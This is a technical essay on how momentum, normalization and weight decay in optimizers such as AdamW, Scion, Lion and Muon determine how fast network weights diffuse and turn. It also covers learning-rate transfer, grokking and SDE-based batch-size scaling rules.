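SGD and AdamW take longer steps when recent gradients agree and shorter ones when they cancel. Some newer optimizers remove this variation by rescaling the momentum at every step. In the simplest case, the optimizer divides the momentum vector by its own length:

w ← w − ηL · m/‖m‖

L is fixed, so every step has length ηL, and we know the update size before training starts. The diffusion rate is harder to calculate because we can no longer consider each gradient's effect separately. If the momentum contained only one gradient, the optimizer would scale it to the full length ηL, however small it was.

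When the length of each step is fixed, a gradient's contribution to a step depends on the other gradients in the momentum. For example, if the momentum is the sum of two gradients at right angles, with lengths 3 and 4, it has length 5. When the optimizer scales it to a step of length 1, the gradients contribute lengths of 0.6 and 0.8. Without the shorter gradient, the longer one would contribute a length of 1.

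We can still define the total update contribution as the sum of a gradient's shares in all steps. These shares add up exactly to the movement of the weights, which is what the random-walk calculation needs. (We could instead ask how much each step would change if we removed the gradient. For the shorter gradient in the example, this gives 0.63 instead of 0.6. In a long run of noise with β = 0.9, the two totals differ by less than 1%.)

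An unusually large gradient greatly reduces the other gradients' shares of a step. If β = 0.9 and the newest gradient is ten times the usual length, the momentum becomes about 4.5 times as long as usual, so every older gradient's share of that step shrinks by the same factor. AdamW with β₂ = 0.999 is much less sensitive to such a gradient.

### Scion and the length of the momentum

Scion, an optimizer from 2025, normalizes different layers by different rules, one of which is the simple rule above. In *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, Chou uses the typical length of the momentum to derive the size of a gradient's total contribution under this rule.

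Suppose the gradients are uncorrelated, with mean zero and root-mean-square length G. If m is an average, as in AdamW, its mean squared length follows from the same sum that gave AdamW's update size:

E‖m‖² = G²(1 − β)/(1 + β)

At β = 0.9, cancellation leaves the momentum only 0.23 times as long as a typical gradient, and the optimizer then stretches it to length L. As in AdamW, a gradient's weights in the momentum sum to one, so its total contribution is −ηLg/‖m‖. With the typical length in place of ‖m‖, the diffusion rate is

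τ = ηL√((1 + β)/(1 − β))

Chou writes γ for the learning rate and α for 1 − β, and calls γ√((2 − α)/α) the effective learning rate. Substituting α = 1 − β turns the square root into √((1 + β)/(1 − β)), the same ratio of diffusion rate to update size as for SGD and AdamW. The effective learning rate is therefore the diffusion rate without the constant L.

Using the typical length is safe when the random vector has many entries, because its length then varies little. Whether m is a running sum or an average makes no difference, because dividing by ‖m‖ cancels any constant factor.

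AdamW divides the momentum by √v, which is computed from squared gradients. Squares don't cancel, so this divisor doesn't depend on β. A normalizing optimizer divides the momentum by its own length, which is what remains after the gradients in it partly cancel. With a higher β, more of the gradients cancel, so the divisor is smaller and each gradient contributes more in total. The table shows the effect of raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 at the same learning rate.

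| Optimizer | Update size | Diffusion rate | Change in η that restores the diffusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD (running sum) | × 3.1 | × 10 | ÷ 10 |
| AdamW | ÷ 3.2 | unchanged | none |
| Normalized momentum | unchanged | × 3.2 | ÷ 3.2 |

Chou provides some indirect evidence for the AdamW row. Changing β and β₂ from 0.9 and 0.999 to 0.99 and 0.99 had almost no effect on the length of the weights in an image classifier trained with AdamC, a version of AdamW whose weight decay coefficient follows the learning rate. Weight length depends on how fast the weights diffuse and how strongly weight decay pulls them back, so this result is expected if the diffusion rate stays the same while the steps become 3.2 times shorter. The test would be stronger if weight length had stabilized, but under AdamC it did not seem to stabilize even in a run of 300 epochs (passes through the data).

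With Nesterov momentum, the optimizer first adds the new gradient g to m as usual, then steps along βm + (1 − β)g, which gives the newest gradient extra weight. The weights each gradient receives over successive steps still sum to one, but the gradients combined in each step cancel less. By Chou's formula, the combined vector is about 16% longer than m at β = 0.9, so the ratio of diffusion rate to update size falls from 4.36 to 3.76.

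### Tests with different amounts of momentum

If the diffusion rate determines how well training works, the best learning rate for Scion should be inversely proportional to √((1 + β)/(1 − β)). Chou tested this on ViT-S/16, a small image classifier that cuts each picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. He trained it on ImageNet for 90 epochs with values of α from 0.01 to 0.5, or β from 0.99 down to 0.5. Over this range the square root falls from 14.1 to 1.7, so the best learning rate should be about eight times higher at β = 0.5 than at β = 0.99.

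The best raw learning rate rose with α, but the best effective rate stayed within a factor of 2, a variation that Chou considers within the spacing between the rates in the sweep. Chou also adjusted the weight decay to keep the lengths of the weights comparable across runs. Without this adjustment, changing the momentum would also have changed the weights' lengths and therefore how fast their directions turned.

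These results are stronger evidence for the random-walk picture than the SGD rule of keeping η/(1 − β) constant, because that rule follows whether successive gradients are independent or nearly identical. With normalized momentum, the two assumptions lead to different predictions. If successive gradients were nearly identical, they wouldn't cancel, so the momentum would be about as long as one gradient at any β, and the best learning rate wouldn't depend on β. But the best raw rate moved at least fourfold, since the predicted shift was eightfold and the error was at most a factor of 2. The sweep measured accuracy, however, and not the distance the weights moved.

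Chou also varied momentum instead of the learning rate. In the baseline run, α stayed at 0.1 while the learning rate fell along a cosine curve. In the other runs, α rose from 0.1 so that the effective rate followed the same curve until α reached a cap of 0.2, 0.5 or 1. At these caps, the effective rate was 69%, 40% and 23% of its starting value. Raising α can't lower it below 23%, because at α = 1 there is no momentum left. Final accuracy matched the baseline for caps up to 0.5, where Chou reports that the approximation for the length of the weights starts to become inaccurate.

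A mistake in some exploratory runs tested the square root in the formula. These runs matched γ(2 − α)/α, without the root, to the cosine curve. The effective rate was therefore still at half its initial value when it should have fallen to a quarter, and accuracy stayed below the baseline until the very end of training. In runs that started from α = 0.02, the same mistake made the effective rate less than half of what Chou had intended, and those models did worse.

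In a more extreme run, α rose linearly from 0.01 to 1 while the learning rate followed its cosine curve. The effective rate fell by about 70% in the first tenth of training. Accuracy improved early but soon levelled off, as it would if the learning rate had decayed too early. Another run used the same schedules but ignored momentum when setting the weight decay. The lengths of its weights and gradients fluctuated widely, but it eventually reached a higher accuracy. Chou suggests that its shorter weights may have compensated for the vanishing effective rate.

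### Lion and the sign function

Lion, an optimizer from 2023, fixes the size of the change to each weight separately. It keeps only the sign of its momentum, so every weight moves by η up or down and the update size is η√C. It uses two momentum constants:

n = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

w ← w − η · sign(n) − ηλw

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

The sign function destroys the simple sum of gradients, so a single gradient no longer has a well-defined share. Kosson and colleagues therefore replace it with a linear approximation. If an entry of n is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, its average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. The straight line that fits the sign best is then

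sign(n) ≈ √(2/π) · n/σ

To find σ, we need the length of n. For uncorrelated gradients, its mean squared length is K times that of a gradient, where

K = (1 − β₁)² + β₁²(1 − β₂)/(1 + β₂)

One gradient has weight 1 − β₁ in its first step and then β₁(1 − β₂), β₁(1 − β₂)β₂ and so on. These weights sum to one, so the mean squared contribution and the diffusion rate are

E‖u‖² = 2η²C/(πK)

τ = η√(2C/(πK))

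The formula for E‖u‖² in *Rotational Equilibrium* has η where this derivation gives η². This looks like a misprint, since the paper's final formula for the length of the weights agrees with η².

Kosson and colleagues ran Lion with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, which gives a diffusion rate τ of about 7.8η√C, compared with η√C for AdamW at the same learning rate. Nine tenths of each gradient's influence on Lion's updates comes through the momentum m, which fades over about a thousand steps, so the random-walk distance τ√n becomes accurate only over many thousands of steps.

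The straight line accounts for 2/π, or 64%, of the squared length of a step. Kosson and colleagues assume that the other 36% cancels on average without much effect on the result. We can check this for a simpler optimizer that takes the sign of ordinary momentum with a single constant β. The arcsine law gives the correlation between the signs of two normal variables with mean zero: if the variables have correlation ρ, their signs have correlation (2/π) arcsin ρ. Momentum entries k steps apart have correlation βᵏ, so the squared diffusion rate, in units of the squared update size, is

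1 + 2 · (2/π) · [arcsin β + arcsin β² + arcsin β³ + …]

At β = 0.9 this equals 13.28, and the diffusion rate is 3.64 update sizes. The linear approximation gives √(2/π) × 4.36 = 3.48, which is 4.6% too low because the part of each step that it leaves out is similar in neighbouring steps and so doesn't fully cancel.

The error is much smaller for Lion with the constants above. The arcsine law gives 7.85η√C and the approximation gives 7.82η√C, because even neighbouring values of n have a correlation of only about 0.05. Pure noise largely cancels in m, and the newest gradient makes up 96% of the mean squared length of n. The approximation assumes a normal distribution, which must therefore come mostly from a single minibatch gradient. If that gradient has many entries near zero and a few very large ones, the factor is below 0.80. Kosson and colleagues note that the factor can in principle be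 anywhere from 1/√C to 1.

### Muon and the matrix sign

Muon normalizes a whole weight matrix at once. It applies an operation called the matrix sign to the momentum matrix, which sets all the nonzero singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches a set of perpendicular inputs) to 1. The result always has length √r, where r is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The update size therefore doesn't depend on β, and differences in the diffusion rate come entirely from the correlation between steps.

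Wen and colleagues describe this correlation with a function κ(ρ). If two matrices of normally distributed numbers have correlation ρ between matching entries, κ(ρ) is the correlation between their matrix signs. With independent gradients, two momentum matrices h steps apart have correlation βʰ, so the corresponding updates have correlation κ(βʰ).

To show that κ(βʰ) never exceeds βʰ, Wen and colleagues write the function as a series:

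κ(ρ) = a₁ρ + a₂ρ² + a₃ρ³ + …

The coefficients are nonnegative and add up to one, so κ(ρ) is a weighted average of ρ, ρ², ρ³ and higher powers. For ρ between 0 and 1, none of these powers is larger than ρ, so κ(ρ) isn't either. The matrix sign can therefore weaken the correlation that momentum creates but not strengthen it. At the same β and update size, Muon diffuses at most as fast as an optimizer that divides the momentum by its length.

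How much slower diffusion is depends on the shape of the matrix. At β = 0.9, the diffusion rate is 3.64 update sizes for a 1 × 1 matrix, where the matrix sign is the ordinary sign and κ is the arcsine law. The rate is close to 4.36 for a matrix with one long row, where the matrix sign is ordinary normalization.

For a large square matrix, the known distribution of singular values gives a₁ = (8/(3π))² ≈ 0.72. The even coefficients are zero because negating a matrix negates its matrix sign, so the coefficients of ρ³ and higher odd powers add up to the remaining 0.28. At β = 0.9, the diffusion rate is therefore between 3.74 and 3.93 update sizes, 10 to 14% below the value for ordinary normalization. For a large matrix four times as wide as it is high, a₁ is about 0.93 and the reduction is only 2 or 3%.

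This probably explains a discrepancy that Chou could not account for. Scion also applies the matrix sign to most weight matrices, and Chou treated this operation as ordinary normalization. In simulations with random gradients, the length of the weights matched the prediction very well for 384 × 1536 matrices but differed from it by up to about 10% for 384 × 384 matrices. With weak weight decay, this length is proportional to the diffusion rate, so κ predicts a shortfall of about the right size for the square matrices and a much smaller one for the wide ones. The effect was too small to matter in the ImageNet sweep, because even for square matrices the reduction is 8 to 15% at every β Chou tried, whereas the best effective rate could vary by up to a factor of 2.

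Wen and colleagues assume that the noise is equally strong in every direction and that Muon computes the matrix sign exactly. In practice, the noise is uneven, and many implementations use a faster approximation of the matrix sign.

The function κ also affects comparisons between Muon and AdamW. Moonlight, a variant of Muon, scales each update to a root-mean-square value of 0.2 per weight before multiplying by η, close to AdamW's 0.229 at β = 0.9. But equal step sizes don't give equal diffusion rates. When both optimizers use the same learning rate on large square matrices, weights diffuse 21 to 25% more slowly with Moonlight than with AdamW at β = 0.9, but 7 to 13% faster at β = 0.95.

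## Weight decay and the rate at which weight directions turn

For most weights in a modern network, the change in direction matters more than the distance moved. Moving a weight vector of length 2 by a distance of 1 can turn it by up to 30°, while the same movement turns a vector of length 100 by less than 1°.

A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. The sum equals the length of the weight vector, times the length of the input vector, times the cosine of the angle between them. The direction of the weights therefore determines which inputs the neuron responds to, while their length only scales its responses. A normalization layer after the neuron cancels this scaling. Even without normalization, lengths are partly arbitrary. If the activation between two layers is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, we can double the weights and biases of the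 first layer and halve the weights of the second without changing the output.

Some experiments have kept the lengths of the weights fixed during training. Kosson and colleagues modified standard optimizers to hold each neuron's weight vector at its initial length and turn it by a chosen average angle per step. Using the settings from the ordinary AdamW runs without further tuning, a small GPT-2 reached the same loss on web text as with AdamW, 3.18, and an image classifier reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 92.2% for AdamW. Wen and colleagues proposed Hyperball, which fixes the lengths of whole weight matrices and of their updates. In tests on models with 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW needed 20 to 30% more training data to match Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay.

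Turning speed matters much more. In another experiment, Kosson and colleagues changed the turning speed of half the neurons in an image classifier by a factor of about three. Even after they retuned the weight decay, the classifier did only about as well as a network half as wide.

### Growth against decay

Without weight decay, a random walk makes a weight vector longer and longer. With weight decay, the length settles where growth and shrinkage balance.

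Suppose AdamW is training a weight vector of length R. In one step, weight decay shortens the vector to (1 − ηλ)R. The newest gradient makes a total contribution of root-mean-square length τ. In a random walk, this contribution is perpendicular to the existing weights on average, because they depend only on earlier gradients. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new mean squared length is

(1 − ηλ)²R² + τ²

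The length is stable when this equals R², which gives

R² = τ² / (2ηλ − η²λ²) ≈ τ² / (2ηλ)

Since τ = η√C for AdamW, the equilibrium length is

R = √(ηC / (2λ))

Growth adds the same amount to the squared length at every step, while decay removes a fixed fraction of it, so a vector's length moves toward the value at which the two balance, whether it starts above or below it. With η = 0.0006 and λ = 0.1, a GPT-2 neuron with 768 incoming weights settles at a length of about 1.5.

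Each step multiplies the gap between the squared length and its equilibrium value by (1 − ηλ)², so for this neuron the gap takes about 8,300 steps to fall to 37% of its initial size. While the gap remains, the vector turns faster than it would at equilibrium if it is too short, and slower if it is too long.

For plain SGD on scale-invariant weights, the balance doesn't depend on the random-walk picture, because every minibatch gradient is exactly perpendicular to the weights, even if it closely resembles the previous gradient. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, proves that the balance is exact for any stationary state, even if the network also trains weights that are not scale-invariant. Finding the predicted length is therefore no evidence that gradients are independent with plain SGD, but it is some evidence with momentum, because the length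 then also depends on how gradients combine over several steps.

### The rotational diffusion rate

The rotational diffusion rate is τ divided by the length of the weight vector. At equilibrium, τ cancels:

τ/R = √(2ηλ)

This is an angle in radians per square root of a step. It doesn't depend on β, the number of weights or the size of the gradients.

Decoupled weight decay is the only property of AdamW that the derivation uses, so the same rate applies to Lion, Muon and normalized momentum. If one of these optimizers has a higher diffusion rate, its weight vectors become longer in the same proportion, so they turn no faster over many steps.

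The angle turned in a single step does depend on the optimizer. For AdamW it is approximately

√(2ηλ) · √((1 − β)/(1 + β))

At β = 0.9, AdamW's rotation per step is the rotational diffusion rate divided by 4.36. For Muon on a large square matrix, the divisor is between 3.74 and 3.93. At the same ηλ, Muon therefore turns such a matrix 11 to 17% farther per step than AdamW, but both turn it equally far over many steps.

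The usual form of SGD with momentum adds λw to the gradient before the momentum sum, so the decay also builds up through momentum. One step's decay term eventually removes a fraction ηλ/(1 − β) of the weights, which takes the place of ηλ in the formula:

τ/R = √(2ηλ/(1 − β))

Kosson and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, with η = 0.1, λ = 0.0001 and β = 0.9. These settings give an angle of 0.19° per step and a rotational diffusion rate of 0.81° per root step. With decoupled decay, the same settings would give a diffusion rate of 0.26° per root step.

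With the older combination of Adam and L2 regularization, weights with large gradients decay less, so the equilibrium turning rate depends on gradient size. In Kosson and colleagues' best run with this combination, turning rates varied about thirtyfold across layers, while under AdamW they were similar. Test accuracy was 94.1% with L2 and 94.7% with AdamW. Keeping the update directions of Adam with L2 but imposing AdamW's turning rates raised accuracy to 94.5%, which suggests that unequal turning caused most of the difference.

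### Checking the equilibrium formulas

Kosson and colleagues first tested the formulas on a single layer of 128 neurons with 128 inputs each, followed by normalization. The layer had nothing to learn, because at every step they drew random inputs and random gradients for the outputs, then backpropagated these gradients to the weights. They gave the inputs and outputs different fixed scales so that gradient sizes varied between weights, as in a real network. Over 15,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the average length and turning angle settled at the predicted values for SGD with momentum, AdamW, Adam with L2 and Lion.

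The length is the more useful check on the diffusion rate. For AdamW, Kosson and colleagues used η = 0.0125 and λ = 0.08, so the vectors should grow from an initial length of about 0.58 to 3.2. If successive steps were uncorrelated, growth would depend on the update size instead of the diffusion rate, and at β = 0.9 the length would settle at 0.73. The simulation therefore supports how the diffusion rate accounts for momentum. It does not test whether real gradients are independent, since Kosson and colleagues made these gradients independent.

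They also measured the angle per step in real networks, and it converged to the prediction in all the scale-invariant layers of ResNet-50 and of a GPT-2 modified to make each neuron's weights scale-invariant. The last layer of ResNet-50, which is not scale-invariant, turned more slowly. Its gradients had a component along the weights that counteracted some of the decay. In an unmodified GPT-2, the formula was a reasonable approximation for most layers, but some deviated from it.

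Some runs never come near equilibrium. For a translation model, Kosson and colleagues used η = 0.0005 and λ = 0.0001, so the squared length would need about 10 million steps to get most of the way to equilibrium, but the run had 22,021. At the equilibrium rate, a random walk would turn the weights by less than 3° over the whole run. When the fixed-length optimizer imposed this rate, the translation score fell from 34.6 to 20.0. Raising λ to 0.4 brought the score back to 34.7.

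Learning-rate schedules also push weights out of equilibrium. If the learning rate falls quickly near the end of training, weight decay can't shorten the vectors fast enough, so they turn more slowly than the formula predicts. *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* notes that the turning rate can even fall while the learning rate stays constant, because the weights are still growing. The paper compares a cosine schedule with one that holds the learning rate constant for most of training and then lowers it. A theory based on learning rates alone incorrectly predicted which schedule would perform better for language models of 124 million and 720 million parameters. Applying a similar theory to the predicted turning rates gave the correct answer.

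### How directions forget

The angle between two directions cannot grow as √n forever. Suppose AdamW is at equilibrium and we compare the weights now with the weights n steps later. By then, weight decay has multiplied the old vector by (1 − ηλ)ⁿ. The rest of the new vector comes from later gradients and is perpendicular to the old vector on average. Both vectors have length R, so the expected cosine of the angle between them is

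(1 − ηλ)ⁿ

When n is small, this is about 1 − nηλ. The cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so θ ≈ √(2ηλ) · √n, which matches the rotational diffusion rate. Over longer spans the angle levels off at 90°, because almost nothing remains of the old vector and the two directions are unrelated.

With ηλ = 4 · 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.9, the weights turn by 0.37° in one step, and their rotational diffusion rate is 1.62° per root step. The expected cosine falls to 37% after 1/(ηλ) = 2,500 steps. We can call this number of steps the memory of the direction. The table compares the √n law with the angle that corresponds to the expected cosine.

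| Steps | √n law | Expected cosine | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.2° | 0.961 | 16.1° |
| 1,000 | 51.2° | 0.670 | 47.9° |
| 2,500 | 81.0° | 0.368 | 68.4° |
| 5,000 | 114.6° | 0.135 | 82.2° |
| 10,000 | 162.1° | 0.018 | 89.0° |

Momentum delays the fall of the cosine by about nine steps, which is noticeable at 100 steps and negligible at 1,000. The √n law overestimates the angle by 7% after 1,000 steps and by 18% after 2,500. After 10,000 steps, the new direction is unrelated to the old one, but the law predicts an almost complete reversal.

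The distance between the old and new weights levels off too, at √2 R. This equals τ/√(ηλ), the distance a random walk without decay would cover in 2,500 steps. The weights typically get no farther than this from any earlier position in equilibrium, however long training continues at these settings.

When SGD applies weight decay inside the momentum, ηλ/(1 − β) again replaces ηλ. With the ResNet-50 settings above, the memory is 10,000 steps, or about two passes through ImageNet.

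### Runs with the same product

If only the turning rate matters, doubling the learning rate and halving the weight decay should change the lengths of the weights but not how well the network learns. Wen and colleagues tested this with two AdamW runs, one at η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 and the other at η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. Both have ηλ = 4 · 10⁻⁴, the product used in the table. The equilibrium formula predicts weights twice as long in the run with the higher learning rate, because η/λ is four times as large.

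In layer 9, Wen and colleagues measured the matrices that compute queries and keys, which the network uses to decide which earlier words to attend to. The lengths of these matrices roughly doubled, as predicted. Measured by distance alone, the weights diffused about twice as fast in one run as in the other, yet the two training-loss curves nearly coincided.

The equivalence does not hold over a wider range of learning rates. Kosson and colleagues trained a small image classifier with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.3 while holding ηλ at 5 · 10⁻⁴, and accuracy varied considerably. Weight decay is usually applied to weight vectors but not to biases or to the adjustable scaling factors called gains, so the speed at which biases and gains change depends on η alone. At the lowest learning rates they hardly moved, and accuracy was about the same as when they were frozen. At the highest, they changed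 so fast that accuracy fell. The same pattern appeared with the optimizer that fixes lengths and turning angles, so a slow approach to equilibrium cannot be the whole explanation.

The product ηλ also helps explain when a learning rate tuned on a small network works for a larger one. The maximal update parametrization (μP), a widely used set of rules for this transfer, divides Adam's learning rate by 16 when a network becomes 16 times as wide. If λ stays the same, ηλ falls by a factor of 16, and the equilibrium turning rate falls by a factor of four. If λ rises by a factor of 16, the turning rate doesn't change. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, trained LLaMA language models on 20 billion tokens and found that the best learning rate carried over well only when ηλ stayed fixed.

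This is surprising, because it undoes the smaller relative updates that μP prescribes for wider networks. μP is based on the assumption that a given relative change in the weights produces a larger relative change in the output of a wide layer. That was true only at the start of training. After that, equal relative changes in the weights produced roughly equal relative changes in the outputs at both widths tested. The lower learning rate mattered mainly early on, when it acted as extra warmup. These measurements concern single steps, but at a fixed β the rotational diffusion rate changes with ηλ in the same proportion as the angle per step.

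### Does perpendicular growth matter?

*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* challenges the geometric explanation of weight length. Chou divides each AdamW update into a part parallel to the weight vector and a part perpendicular to it. His "renormalized" AdamW rescales each layer after the update so that the perpendicular part still turns the weights but only the parallel part changes their length.

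If perpendicular growth were essential to the balance, the weights should become much shorter and turn much faster. Chou trained ViT-S/16 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and found almost no change. Accuracy was 77.15%, compared with 77.45% for ordinary AdamW, and the weights and gradients had nearly the same lengths throughout training. He concluded that the geometric argument was wrong and questioned whether equal turning rates across layers matter much in general.

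Momentum makes this test much weaker than it looks. Suppose momentum spreads the effect of one gradient over two equal steps of length 1, both perpendicular to an initial weight vector of length 100. The first step raises the squared length of the weights from 10,000 to 10,001. The second raises it to 10,004, because the two steps together move the weights a distance of 2 perpendicular to the initial vector. Of the 3 units the second step adds, 1 is the step's own squared length. The other 2 arise because the weights already include the first step, so the second is not quite perpendicular to them. Chou's procedure counts those 2 units as parallel growth and keeps them.

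Momentum spreads each gradient over many steps, which increases the parallel part's share of the growth in squared length. The squared length grows by about τ² per step, which at β = 0.9 is 19 times the squared update size. In the norm recursion of Wen and colleagues, 18/19 of this growth comes from the step's alignment with the weights. The rest is the squared length of the step itself, nearly all of which is perpendicular to the weights, so the perpendicular part supplies only about 1/19 of the growth. Removing the perpendicular part should multiply the equilibrium length by √(18/19), a reduction of 2.7%, and make the weights turn 2.7% faster. A change this small would be hard to see in Chou's plots.

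So the experiment shows that single steps do not lengthen the weights mainly by being perpendicular to them, but it doesn't rule out that total contributions are perpendicular. A new gradient's total future contribution can be perpendicular to the current weights even though its later pieces align with the weights at that point, which already include the earlier pieces. Kosson and colleagues made the same point about single steps, which is why they derived the equilibrium from total contributions. Chou's own derivation of Scion's effective learning rate also includes the alignment between steps and weights.

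A test with less momentum would be more informative. At β = 0.5, the perpendicular part supplies a third of the growth, and removing it should shorten the weights by about 18%. With no momentum, the perpendicular part supplies all of the growth, so renormalized weights following a random walk would shrink towards zero and turn faster and faster.

The experiment also provides little evidence about equal turning rates, because at β = 0.9 renormalization should speed up every layer by about the same 2.7% and leave their relative rates unchanged.

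### A hard case from grokking

Some networks memorize their training examples quickly but learn to answer new ones correctly only much later, a delay called grokking. Truong, Truong and colleagues studied grokking in small transformers that learned addition modulo a prime number (*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, 2026). They used AdamW with η = 0.001, λ = 1 and β = 0.9, and measured how far the weights of the whole network turned after memorization.

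The networks typically memorized their examples after about 200 steps and answered new ones correctly after about 3,000. Around that transition, their weights turned by about 47°, an average of 0.017° per step over 2,800 steps. The equilibrium formula √(2ηλ) gives 2.6° per step, so the weights seem to have turned about 150 times more slowly than that.

Much of this gap comes from comparing different quantities. The 2.6° figure is the rotational diffusion rate, per square root of the number of steps, and does not include the factor by which momentum shortens each step. Including that factor at β = 0.9 gives a predicted angle per step of 0.59°, which reduces the gap to a factor of 35.

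The remaining comparison is unfair because 0.017° is a net angle divided by the number of steps, and most of the turning in a random walk cancels out. At equilibrium, the expected cosine after 2,800 steps is 0.06, a net angle of about 87°, or only 0.031° per step. Comparing times is more informative because angles level off near 90°. An equilibrium random walk would turn by 47° in about 390 steps, so these networks took about seven times as long.

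The networks were also far from equilibrium. The length of the full weight vector was about 109 at memorization, while the formula gives an equilibrium length of about 10 for a network with 220,000 weights. At a length of 109, the rotational diffusion rate is 0.25° per root step, a tenth of its equilibrium value. The length had fallen to about 48 by the transition. Assuming it fell exponentially, a random walk would turn the weights by about 21° in 2,800 steps. The weights actually turned more than twice that far.

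In other runs, Truong and colleagues held the length of the weight vector fixed once the networks had memorized their training examples. A random walk at that length would turn the weights by about 41° in 30,000 steps, but they turned by only 13°. None of these networks learned to answer new examples.

The random-walk formula therefore gives too low a value for the ordinary runs and too high a value for those with a fixed length. Neither error is surprising, because Truong and colleagues computed every update from the whole training set, which left no minibatch noise to drive a random walk.

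## How far the comparison with Brownian motion holds

Kosson and colleagues called their analogy with Brownian motion loose, but most of its parts correspond closely.

| Particle in a fluid | Network in training |
|---|---|
| Position | Weight vector |
| Kicks from molecules | Gradient noise |
| Steady outside force, such as gravity | Full gradient |
| Velocity that lasts until friction removes it | Momentum that fades by a factor of β per step |
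| Time | Number of steps |
| Diffusion coefficient D | τ²/(2C) |

The last row follows from the definition of the diffusion coefficient D as half the growth of variance per coordinate per unit of time. In a random walk, the mean squared displacement grows by τ² per step. This is τ²/C for each of the C weights, so D = τ²/(2C). For AdamW, where τ = η√C, D is η²/2 regardless of the size of the network.

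The comparison is weakest for friction. In a fluid, the molecules that kick the particle also slow it down, so at a given temperature, stronger friction comes with stronger kicks. Training has no such link, because we can change the momentum coefficient β without changing the noise in a minibatch gradient.

### The equation for SGD

Physicists describe a particle that drifts and jitters at the same time with a stochastic differential equation. For SGD without momentum, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, write it as

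dX = −∇L(X) dt + √(η/B) · Σ(X)^½ dW

X is the weight vector, and each step of SGD takes η units of the time t. The first term is the drift, in which ∇L is the full gradient. In the second term, dW is the change in a standard Brownian motion over a time dt, which gives every coordinate an independent, normally distributed kick with mean zero and variance dt. The matrix Σ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. Its square root makes the kicks larger in the directions where the gradients vary more, and dividing by B accounts for averaging over the batch.

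One step of the discrete walk corresponds to running the equation for a time dt = η. In that time, the drift moves the weights by about −η∇L, as in SGD. The kicks have variance η, so the mean squared length of the random part is (η/B) · η · S = η²S/B, where S is the mean squared length of the noise in one example's gradient. SGD gives the same value because the noise in a minibatch gradient has a mean squared length of S/B and the optimizer multiplies the gradient by η. If the full gradient is negligible, η²S/B equals τ² for SGD without momentum.

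*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) supplied the mathematical foundations for such equations. But Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) point out in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* that the proof that SGD follows the equation requires unrealistically small learning rates. They tested the equation at ordinary learning rates with a series of modified runs that approximate it more and more closely. Each run divides the learning rate by a number l and takes l times as many steps. This alone would weaken the noise, so each step also combines the gradients of two batches, using weights that add up to one but multiply the variance of the noise by l. For l = 4, the weights are about 1.82 and −0.82.

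For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, the modified runs' accuracy curves stayed close to ordinary SGD's as l increased. With batches of 1,024 and a learning rate eight times higher, they settled on a different curve. The equation can therefore be accurate at some practical learning rates but not others. However, two runs can reach the same accuracy after their weights have moved different distances.

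### Changing the batch size

The equation's main practical use is choosing a new learning rate when the batch size changes. The aim is for the weights to move the same way per training example, so that a run with large batches and few steps resembles one with small batches and many steps.

Each step of SGD with learning rate η uses B examples. Per example, the full gradient moves the weights by η/B times its own length, and the noise adds (η²S/B)/B = (η/B)²S to the mean squared displacement, where S is the total variance of the per-example gradients. Both depend on the learning rate and batch size only through η/B, so the learning rate should be proportional to the batch size to keep them unchanged. If we raise B from 256 to 1,024 and η from 0.1 to 0.4, the diffusion rate per step quadruples, but the same number of examples takes a quarter as many steps, so the weights diffuse equally far.

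AdamW's diffusion rate doesn't depend on the batch size B. At learning rate η, the noise adds η²C to the mean squared displacement per step, or η²C/B per example. The amount per example stays the same if η is proportional to √B. This scaling also keeps the drift per example the same as long as noise dominates, because the full gradient then moves the weights by an amount proportional to η√B per step, or η/√B per example.

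If the full gradient is much larger than the minibatch noise, AdamW moves each weight in a steady direction by about the learning rate η per step. To keep progress per example constant, η must then scale in proportion to the batch size B. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues show in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) that no stochastic differential equation can approximate the optimizer in this case.

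Krizhevsky in 2014 and Goyal and colleagues in 2017 found the linear rule for SGD by experiment, before these derivations. Some researchers expected a square-root rule for SGD too, which follows from holding the diffusion rate constant per step instead of per example. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) derives the linear rule by adding up n consecutive updates. This derivation doesn't require the noise in a single update to be normally distributed, as long as the equation describes the sum well.

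Li and colleagues also worked out when the linear rule must fail in networks with normalization layers. By the criterion in their experiments, it fails when the batch grows by a factor of more than 2(1 + N/G), where N and G are the mean squared lengths of the noise and the full gradient in the original run. If N is ten times G, the limit is a 22-fold increase, which brings the batch to roughly twice the critical batch size. In their tests, the rule failed close to the predicted batch sizes.

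Malladi and colleagues derived the equation for Adam, in which k steps correspond to a time of kη² instead of kη. This agrees with AdamW's diffusion rate, which gives each weight a mean squared displacement of kη² after k steps. They tested the square-root rule on CIFAR-10 with batches from 256 to 8,192 and found accuracy gaps of at most 3%. For larger models, the gaps were at most 1.5% in image classification and 0.5 in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text.

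### Momentum, weight decay and Muon

Malladi and colleagues' rule also multiplies 1 − β by the same factor as the batch size, so that momentum averages over the same number of examples. For example, quadrupling the batch lowers β from 0.9 to 0.6. This change to β doesn't affect AdamW's diffusion rate, but it keeps the short-term movement similar too. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a family of rules that preserve both the memory and the noise, with the square-root rule at one end.

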